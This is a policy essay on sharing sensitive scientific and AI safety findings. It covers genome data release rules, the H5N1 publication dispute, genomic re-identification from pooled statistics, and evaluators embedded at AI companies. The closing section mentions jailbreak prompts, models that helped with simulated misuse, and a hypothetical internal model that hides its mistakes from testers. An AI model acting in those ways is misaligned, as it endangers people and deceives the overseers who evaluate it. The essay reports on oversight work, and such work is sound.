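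More seriously, the rule fitted American law better than German law. American grantees kept their patent rights under the Bayh-Dole Act, but Germany had to set aside part of its national policy.

Enforcement was uneven too. Some American centres still fell short of the rule in 1998, the year Collins and his colleagues wrote to Matsubara. The funders were more lenient about technical delays than about delays a government had ordered. This made some sense, because a laboratory with unreliable software would probably improve, while a government policy could last for years and others might copy it.

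The ban on privileged access still seems fair, in the sense that no member could reasonably object to it while reading everyone else's data for free.

The one-day limit is harder to defend as a way to prevent free riding between countries, because a longer delay that applied to everyone would also have prevented it. But a longer delay would have let the big sequencing centres study their data before anyone else. The funders chose to prevent this, which disadvantaged countries without a grace period more than others.

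### Why the threat of exclusion worked

Collins and Patrinos could credibly threaten to go on without Germany because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have paid for the whole human sequence themselves. The Jena laboratory, the largest German contributor, produced 1.2% of the sequence. Losing it would have been a nuisance, but another centre could have done the same work.

Exclusion would have been much worse for the German scientists. They were trying to catch up in a field their country had avoided for decades, and this was the most prestigious project in it. The ministry said afterwards that it had changed its policy mainly to spare them distress and keep them equal members of the research community. The leading sequencers in Germany, Japan and France also favoured daily release, so the foreign funders had allies in each country who could argue for it.

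It was also easy to see who was breaking the rule, because each laboratory had announced which regions it was sequencing and anyone could check whether the data had appeared. Collins, Patrinos and Morgan could tell that Japanese sequence was missing, even though they could not discover why JST was holding it. If an AI company kept the results of a safety test to itself, outsiders might never know the results existed.

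Most of these disputes ended with a narrow exemption from national policy. Germany kept its scheme for drug companies but exempted the sequencing consortium. Japan let Sakaki's programme release its data without changing the general rules, and France applied daily release to Genoscope's own projects. Each government kept its wider plans for commercial research, and the consortium got the human sequence it needed. But the release rule covered only the exempted work, so a German laboratory studying what genes do could still give the drug companies a first look at its data until 2004.

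## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: findings judged too dangerous to print

In late 2011, two groups submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus, and biologists had to ask whether the findings would help someone start an epidemic. Nobody in the genome project had to ask that about a DNA sequence. People rarely caught H5N1, and those who did had usually handled infected poultry, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died.

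In two studies funded by the NIH, Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin tested whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. Both found that it could in ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a substitute for people. The finding mattered for public health because nobody had known whether the virus was capable of this, but a full account of the experiments might also help someone make a pandemic virus on purpose.

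### The request to remove details

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the story soon made news worldwide. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The NSABB is a panel of outside experts that advises the American government, with members from microbiology and public health as well as law enforcement and scientific publishing.

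The board decided unanimously that neither paper should be published in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It would accept versions that left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Health officials would still learn that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but readers would not get instructions for making one.

On 20 December the government passed this request to the two journals. *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, called the move unprecedented. The request was not binding, and no American law stopped scientists from posting such work online themselves. The government also promised to find a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

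A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments meant to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They still thought the work was safe and important but wanted to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. In the end the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

### Two meetings and a reversal

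The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full, but only after more discussion of safety and public concern. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that they also supported extending the pause on experiments with new laboratory-made versions of the virus. Research on the natural virus would continue.

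Some members of this panel had a stake in the outcome, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the American institute that had funded them. But the panel was more international than the American board, and its members knew a great deal about flu.

The US government then asked its own board to look at revised versions of the papers. The board met on 29 and 30 March, talked to the authors, heard unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was changing in the wild, and received a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all the members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points.

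The majority had come to believe that the papers were less dangerous than they had seemed, because the revised versions did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to someone who wanted to do harm. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because some of the evidence was unpublished and some was secret.

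The board considered practicality as well as danger. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* the members had learned that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on."

The NIH, which Francis Collins now directed, accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

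### Why the compromise failed

Removing the details failed as a compromise, although it had looked sensible and both the board's majority and its minority still wanted such an option in March. To see why, suppose a government laboratory in Vietnam finds an unusual H5N1 virus in a dead duck. Its scientists want to compare the virus with the withheld results to check whether it is getting closer to spreading between people.

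Someone would have to decide whether this laboratory had a legitimate need to know. Nobody had agreed whether that should be an American agency, the WHO, the journals or the authors, or what evidence an applicant would have to provide. If approved, the laboratory would need a secure way to receive the details. Its scientists would then want to discuss them with their technicians, their ministry and perhaps colleagues across the border. Surveillance of bird flu depends on many laboratories in many countries, so giving the details to enough of them to be useful might have made it impossible to keep the details secret.

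The board wrote that a system of this kind also raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues". For example, American export rules generally exempt research results that scientists publish openly. Details deliberately left out of a paper might lose that exemption, so emailing them to Vietnam could require a licence. People can also file public records requests for documents held by a federal agency, and it was unclear whether the government could refuse to give one person an unclassified paper it had already given to another. Classifying the details would have made them even harder to share with foreigners. *One Study, Two Paths* adds that it could have damaged cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

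The countries where H5N1 was circulating also had a claim on the results. Researchers depended on them for virus samples, and in 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending samples abroad, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members settled that dispute only in May 2011, by agreeing that countries would share viruses and receive some of the benefits. On 30 December, ten days after the American request, the WHO warned that the new research could undermine this agreement, in a statement reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012). A country that supplied viruses but needed Washington's permission to read the findings would have had good reason to stop supplying them. The American board recognised this in March, when it worried that the United States would seem to be withholding information that could protect people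 elsewhere.

The review also came very late. Fouchier had received his NIH grant several years before the Malta conference, and his laboratory had upgraded its safety precautions for the project. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, discussed the case in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any rule, and thought that the authorities had paid attention to laboratory safety without realising that publication was a separate risk.

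By the time the board saw the papers, journalists had already reported that the experiment worked. Removing the details could still have reduced what Bostrom calls the data hazard, but it was too late to reduce the idea hazard, because other scientists knew that the result was achievable. The board expected more laboratories to consider similar experiments.

### The arguments over printing the details

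The main public health argument for printing the papers was that they could improve surveillance. Health officials who knew what to look for might recognise a dangerous strain in birds or pigs sooner. They could also use the results when deciding which strains to make vaccines against and how much vaccine to store.

The dissenters doubted that this would help soon. The virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, so officials who focused on the laboratory results could miss something more important. The dissenters also pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. This was a good reply to anyone who expected the papers to provide an early warning, but a weaker reply to the argument about vaccines, because manufacturers need months to prepare and even an uncertain clue about which strains to worry about may be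 useful.

The ordinary scientific argument for openness also applied. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that other researchers check a result by repeating the work. They cannot do this if the methods are missing. But repetition was one of the things people feared in this case. In December the board had worried about deliberate misuse and, to a lesser extent, accidents in other laboratories.

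Supporters of publication could also argue that it was too late for secrecy, because the result had been announced and reviewers, editors and officials had already seen the papers. The early publicity weakened the case for secrecy, but withholding the details could still be useful. People who had heard about the experiment did not necessarily know how to do it, and Fouchier had stopped discussing the disputed details in public.

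The opponents' best argument was that publication is irreversible, whereas journals that waited could still print the details later if they turned out to be harmless. Waiting was also risky, because H5N1 was still circulating and might have started to spread between people in the meantime. This seems to favour a short delay with a definite end, which is roughly what happened. The first paper appeared about four months after the government's request, and in that time the researchers corrected some misunderstandings about their work.

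The board's majority changed their minds about how dangerous these two papers were, but left open what to do with a worse one. They said that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters and the director of the centre that publishes CIDRAP, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road", according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

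### An export licence for a manuscript

Many officials in Fouchier's own government wanted to stop the publication but had no law designed for the purpose. According to a presentation in the files of UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, they thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. European Union rules required a licence to export certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and Dutch ministers decided in March 2012 that this covered sending the detailed paper to *Science*, an American journal.

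Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, which could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000. He later applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April, a week after the NIH approved publication.

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the requirement. The European rules exempted basic research, and Fouchier said his work was basic. Van der Bruggen thought this was inconsistent with Fouchier's statements elsewhere that the research was meant to help prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, partly because of the Netherlands' international duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need a permit in future.

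In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had already received its licence, so the judges held that the lower court should never have heard the case. They did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government was entitled to require a licence. The Dutch government still considered itself vindicated. Van der Bruggen said that scientists generally assumed they still had to apply, and that anyone who objected should go to court before asking for a licence.

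This left odd gaps. A scientist who published in a Dutch journal might not need a licence, even though people outside Europe could read the article online within minutes. It was also unclear whether the rule applied to emails or conference talks. Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta without a licence, and no court ruling could undo that disclosure.

Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could enforce its decision. But an export licence was a poor tool for judging a scientific paper, because officials could only allow or refuse the manuscript's export. Like the Americans, they had no system for giving sensitive details to approved scientists.

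The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the start of a project. The government refused in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted this because both were government offices and neither was independent. A voluntary code of conduct had existed since 2007, but it could not replace such a commission. Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board and believed his research complied with it. Van der Bruggen explained that the code was meant to make scientists think about the risks and gave no definite answers about particular experiments.

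### American rules since 2012

The American board had asked for risks to be reviewed early in a project, well before there was a manuscript. The government issued a policy based on this principle in the same week as the March 2012 meeting, and added or replaced rules in 2014, 2017 and 2024. In May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the earlier policies and contains the current rules.

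It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers research that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new kinds of host. The research must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by damaging public health, farming or the economy. The definition of such harm explicitly includes information hazards. An experiment with the aims of the 2011 studies would probably be ineligible for federal money today.

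A project that only might have such an outcome can still get funding if a single national review body finds that it does not meet the definition. The body should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals raise these concerns, and the reviewers may check up to a quarter of the statements that say they do not. If a funded project turns out to be dangerous, the scientists must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal grants for up to five years.

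These rules address the lateness of the 2011 review, but they do much less to govern results. Scientists' safety plans can include warning a journal before they submit a paper, and the policy suggests that editors "could consider" a stricter review for risky manuscripts, but nothing requires them to. The policy also creates no way to share a restricted finding with approved scientists, although the board called the need for one urgent in 2012. A laboratory that stumbled on a dangerous result would know whom to notify within a day, but the policy does not specify which foreign health officials could see the result or how to reach them.

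The new rules may even make this harder. They forbid federal funding for biological research in "countries of concern", or by people and institutions abroad on a government list. There are good security reasons for the ban, but a new flu virus could appear in one of those countries, and its scientists would then need to know about the danger.

Many microbiologists think the policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could detect or prevent disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some scientists who support tighter rules still worry that the wording is too vague for them to know what the government will fund (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The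 policy does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, or most research done purely on computers.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the review body and detailed guidance, due in October and November 2026, were in place.

### Agreeing on the rules beforehand

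The genome laboratories could send their sequence to existing public databases. The American government had nowhere to send the H5N1 details when it asked the journals to remove them in December 2011, and it failed to set up a place for them in the roughly three months before its board met again.

It was also a bad time to negotiate, because everyone already knew whose papers were at stake. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, countries that supplied viruses wanted access, and American officials would have taken much of the blame if somebody misused the details. An international consortium could settle these questions more easily before any member has a dangerous result, when no laboratory or government knows whether it will want to publish such a result or read someone else's.

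The members would have to agree on who will judge a finding, and all accept those judges' authority. In 2012 an American board, a WHO meeting and a Dutch ministry each considered Fouchier's paper under different rules. The consortium would also need a list of people already approved to receive sensitive findings, a secure way to reach them, and legal advice from each country that the arrangement was allowed. It could test all this with a harmless document. If it waits for a real finding, it may discover, as the American board did, that its only choices are to publish the details to everyone or withhold them from the people who need them.

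## Genomic data that is no longer open to all

The Human Genome Project could give its sequence to everyone because the sequence revealed very little about any particular person. Geneticists then began comparing the DNA of thousands of people with their medical records to find out which genetic differences go with which diseases. Publishing this data could hurt the volunteers, for instance by exposing a psychiatric diagnosis, and DNA can sometimes identify people even after researchers have removed their names.

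The NIH keeps most of this linked data under controlled access rather than releasing it within a day. Only approved applicants who accept conditions on its use can get it. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the NIH runs or supports 28 databases of individual people's genomic data, and 21 of them restrict access. One holds DNA data and health records from more than 500,000 people.

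### Applying for the data

Suppose a researcher in Toronto wants to know whether a genetic variant makes asthma worse, and an NIH database has DNA and medical records from several thousand people with asthma. She applies for access and describes her project. One of the NIH's data access committees then checks whether the project fits what the participants agreed to, since some people consent only to research on a particular disease or do not want companies to use their data. The committee also considers whether the research could lead to discrimination against a group.

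If the committee approves, she must accept an agreement called a Data Use Certification. She may use the data only for the project she described, and may not try to identify anyone or pass the data on. She has to store it securely and report any breach within 24 hours of discovering it.

Every year the researcher must report on her work and apply again. The committee checks whether she has kept to her stated purpose, cited the database and worked only with approved colleagues. If she has broken the terms, the NIH can suspend her access or require a plan to fix the problem.

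Most applicants succeed. The NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, and its committees approved around 78%.

### Finding one person in the averages

For some years the NIH still gave everyone access to pooled statistics from these studies, such as how common each version of a gene was among participants with diabetes. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that an individual could be found in such averages, which geneticists had assumed was impossible. They were mainly interested in forensic science, where investigators may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people.

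The method requires a person's DNA profile, the study's pooled statistics, and figures for a comparison population with similar ancestry. For each SNP, or single-base difference between people, it calculates how far the person's profile is from the comparison population's figure and subtracts how far it is from the study's. A positive result means the profile is closer to the study's figure.

Suppose a SNP has two versions, A and B, and 40% of the copies in the population are A. Ben inherited A from both parents, so 100% of his copies are A. If a study includes Ben and 99 people who together match the population exactly, 40.6% of the copies in the study are A. Ben is 60 percentage points from the population and 59.4 from the study, so he is 0.6 points closer to the study.

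One SNP proves nothing, because a random group of 100 people would typically differ from the population's figure by about 3.5 points. But these chance errors mostly cancel out over many SNPs, while Ben's DNA always shifts the study's figures towards his own. With 10,000 independent SNPs like this one, the typical error in the average falls to 0.035 points, and Ben's 0.6 points is about 17 times as large. Real data are messier, because this shift is smaller at SNPs where Ben carries B, and people tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together.

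In simulations, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone who had contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. Laboratories were already measuring about 500,000 SNPs at a time. The researchers also tested mixtures of real DNA from known people. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor, with no false positives.

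An attacker would need to have Ben's DNA profile already, although a parent's could also work. The attacker would then learn that Ben had taken part in the study. If the statistics covered only people with a certain disease, the attacker would also learn that Ben had it.

### Ten years of caution

The NIH removed the pooled statistics from the public parts of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the article appeared (NIH, 2008). Elizabeth Nabel, who helped oversee the data, thought it unlikely that anyone's privacy had suffered. "We wanted to err on the side of caution," she said in an interview quoted by Open Access News (2008). Zerhouni and Nabel (2008), in *Protecting Aggregate Genomic Data*, promised to address the policy questions "in short order and over the coming months".

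University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018) reproduces the announcement of 1 November 2018, in which the NIH reopened the pooled results of most of its studies after ten years. The NIH continued to restrict results from studies with particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. Institutions had until 1 May 2019 to make the transition, and UC Irvine (2018) told its researchers they could ask for more time.

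Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that pooled results had continued to appear in journals and other public databases throughout the decade. The NIH still knew of no case of anyone using them to identify a participant, except in research meant to show that it was possible. This is only limited evidence of safety, because someone who identified a participant this way would have little reason to announce it. But it suggests that the restriction achieved little, since similar results were available elsewhere. The NIH was probably right to act quickly in 2008, when it did not know how serious the problem was, but it set no date for reconsidering the restriction.

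### Countries of concern

Until 2024, the NIH's committees used the same criteria for foreign and American applicants. But American intelligence agencies were warning that foreign governments, especially China's, could use Americans' genomic data to profile people for surveillance or coercion. In February 2024 the president ordered measures to keep such data from "countries of concern", and in April the NIH told its committees to reject new requests from those countries. Scientists there who already had access could still renew it.

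A year later the NIH closed this exception. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), which took effect on 4 April, bars institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access databases. These cover subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development. The notice calls the change a "technical update". A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the NIH was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* reported that geneticists and cancer researchers expected the ban to disrupt important international projects.

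Scientists in China helped produce the human reference sequence and can still download it, but they can no longer apply for the NIH's controlled data on patients.

A reasonable argument for a rule based on countries is that an honest scientist may be unable to refuse a government that demands a copy of the data. The NIH could do very little afterwards, and suspending the scientist's access would punish the wrong person.

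In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including protein data and facial images. Participants could still agree to open release, but their institution would have to confirm that the risk was very low. Databases would have to verify each applicant's identity, review requests in advance and restrict sharing with the countries of concern. Laboratories would have six months to make large sets of human genomic data available, the same period NIH allowed before the Bermuda Principles. The public comment period closed in March 2026.

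In July 2026 Britain's Department of Health and Social Care issued its own guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on giving approved users access to genomic data. American universities are also adding checks. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reported in October that the University of California, Los Angeles would start reviewing what its researchers share with certain countries.

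China also restricts foreign use of its genetic material. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) describes rules published on 11 November that revise a 2023 version. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China. They can use it for research only with a Chinese partner, and the joint project needs approval from the National Health Commission. The earlier version came out two years before the American ban, so the rules are not just a response to it.

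### Grading data on viruses

Data about viruses can also be dangerous because an AI model trained on them might help someone design a worse virus. More than 100 researchers called for controls on such data at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. They did not agree on a particular system, but *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed one that grades data by how much they are likely to help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

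The scheme has five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on traits such as animal viruses' ability to infect new hosts, and level 3 covers data on how easily viruses spread among people and how ill they make those they infect. Level 4 covers data on altered viruses that are more dangerous in these ways than known natural ones. The disputed details of the 2011 bird flu experiments would probably belong there.

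Some evidence supports the idea behind the scheme. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of the training data, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting their sequences.

This also means that leaving out the data may not give lasting protection once a model is public. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the method was effective and selective for protein models, but that further training could weaken it. Restricting access to the data would make such retraining harder. It would do much less about data that people have already downloaded, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on new data.

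They would keep the most sensitive data in trusted research environments, secure computer systems where scientists can use the data without taking it away. An approved scientist sends in a program, the system runs it on the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. Researchers in England already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. An AI model trained on highly hazardous data inside such a system would have to stay there too.

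Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing. They assume that experimental results on how viruses behave are more dangerous than sequences alone, but some models already make useful predictions from sequences. If future models can learn enough that way, many data sets will be at the wrong level. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science* about these proposals, recommends that governments keep the restrictions narrow and regularly reassess them. The biosecurity specialist Jaime Yassif also favours graded access, but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

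Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests a test of this exemption. In the first days of an outbreak, when sharing the data could help most, nobody may know whether the outbreak is significant. Someone would therefore need the authority to lift the restrictions quickly, based on incomplete evidence.

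### Back to Bermuda

Genome scientists returned to the Hamilton Princess Hotel on 25–28 February 2026, exactly thirty years after the meeting that produced the Bermuda Principles. In a statement quoted in Bernews' *30 Years Of Bermuda Principles Celebrated* (2026), the organisers said that 92 people had come from abroad and that 19 countries were represented. They called the conference a resounding success but mentioned no agreement.

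BGI Group (2026), a Shenzhen sequencing company that took part in both the meeting and the original genome project, reported that the meeting ended with an initial draft of a "Bermuda Principles 2.0 Action Framework". According to BGI, the draft treats genomic data as a global public good and promotes "synergy between open sharing and security protection". It also calls for more help for poorer regions and closer coordination between national genome projects.

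These aims are much vaguer than the ones Sulston wrote on the whiteboard in 1996. BGI's summary has no deadlines and no test for deciding which data should stay closed. The NIH now bars BGI from its controlled data because BGI is in China. BGI is also promoting a second human genome project, which would sequence at least 1% of the world's population and keep the results as a shared public resource. That would be difficult under current American and Chinese rules.

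### Breaches, copies and delays

With controlled access, the NIH knows who has its data and what they intend to do with it. It can also withdraw permission, which it cannot do with a sequence in GenBank. Between July 2018 and May 2024, it confirmed 40 violations of its genomic data policy. In ten of them, researchers had only failed to cite the database. Seven involved unapproved research, seven were security breaches such as compromised servers, and three involved unapproved people using the data. The committees imposed penalties in eight cases, and often imposed none on researchers who reported a problem themselves and corrected it quickly.

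Forty violations are few compared with tens of thousands of requests a year, but the true number could be much higher. The NIH learned of these forty from researchers' annual reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers. GAO found that the agency did not routinely check whether users encrypted the data or protected their servers.

Withdrawing permission also does not bring back the data. Most of these databases let approved users download a copy, and the NIH cannot be sure whether someone has deleted it. One exception is All of Us, an NIH programme that is collecting DNA and health records from at least a million Americans. Its users must analyse the data on the programme's own cloud system, which raises an alarm if anyone moves a large amount. *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), still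 recommended tighter limits on access to the programme's detailed participant data, and the NIH agreed.

The delay is harder to measure, since GAO's report gives approval rates but no waiting times. Scientists do complain about access. In *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (*Nature*, 2021), Powell wrote that databases around the world held genetic information on tens of millions of people, but that researchers were struggling to keep it free. Some of the barriers protect patients, whose records the genome project never had to handle. But an application takes time even when the committee approves it, and a scientist who wants to combine many studies may have to meet different conditions for each.

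The ban on certain countries has little to do with how individual scientists have behaved. In fiscal year 2023, about 7% of requests came from the countries of concern, nearly all from China, and the committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests. According to the NIH, none of the 40 violations involved those countries. This record makes it hard to accept one reason the NIH gave GAO for refusing new requests, that it would probably have rejected many of them anyway. It does not settle the security question, because a government that secretly copied the data would not disclose it. But a careful researcher in Shanghai has now lost access because of where she works, while a laboratory elsewhere can often keep its access after a hack if it reports the breach and fixes it quickly.

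## What AI companies share with each other and with outside evaluators

The NIH can set conditions on genomic data because it runs the databases. In AI, the companies that build the most capable models also hold most of the evidence about how those models behave, so they decide who sees it. By late 2026 the leading American developers had agreed to share some findings with one another. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and publish what they found.

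### Six companies and a private agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It also covers threats, meaning evidence about who is trying to steal or manipulate models and how, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or attack a computer system.

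Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. Suppose Google's testers find a wording that gets a Google model to give dangerous advice about a pathogen. Google may send the wording to the other five companies, which can try it on their own models and repair any that fail, but it doesn't have to. A small developer outside the Forum whose model has the same weakness would not receive the wording in either case.

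In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member frontier companies. It also planned to develop tools that were too sensitive to publish, for use by other safety researchers.

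The update gave no figures and did not say which companies had contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six AI companies contribute or two of them provide most of what is shared, whereas they could see which genome laboratories were holding back. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it.

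The same comment makes a good argument for a private channel. A company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers send other developers a worrying result that the company would never let them publish. But a private channel also lets a company deal with an embarrassing failure without its customers ever learning of it.

### Rivals as testers

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Anthropic's to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while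 OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A rival has a strong reason to look for faults, which helps with the concern Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised in 2023 that developers would choose lenient evaluators. But neither company gave away much, because the models were already on sale and each could have run many of the same tests as a paying customer. Letting a competitor study an unreleased model would be much riskier.

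By September 2026 the cooperation had widened. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this with aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The three also plan to set up a standards body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by early 2027 and intend to do so without government oversight.

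That last detail weakens Lehane's comparison. American airlines share much of their safety data through a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration, their regulator, operates with them. Funders enforced the Bermuda rules. Nobody outside the three AI companies would have similar power over their standards body, and the companies would write the standards that their own models had to meet.

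### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies can show an independent evaluator more than they could show a rival, because the evaluator has no competing product. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they proposed to start by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could see how the companies train, test and use their models.

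Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore study the evidence on the public's behalf and publish "reasoned conclusions". Anthropic said evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

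EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the METR team office space and company equipment. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information from its reports, but describes these redactions as narrow. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot block a report. The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

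OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one particular type of training, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests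 for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an internal model hides its mistakes from testers while the released version does not, the public report could discuss only the released version. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redaction.

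This restriction leaves a serious gap, because companies use new models internally before release, and a model can do harm there too. Transluce can at least publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

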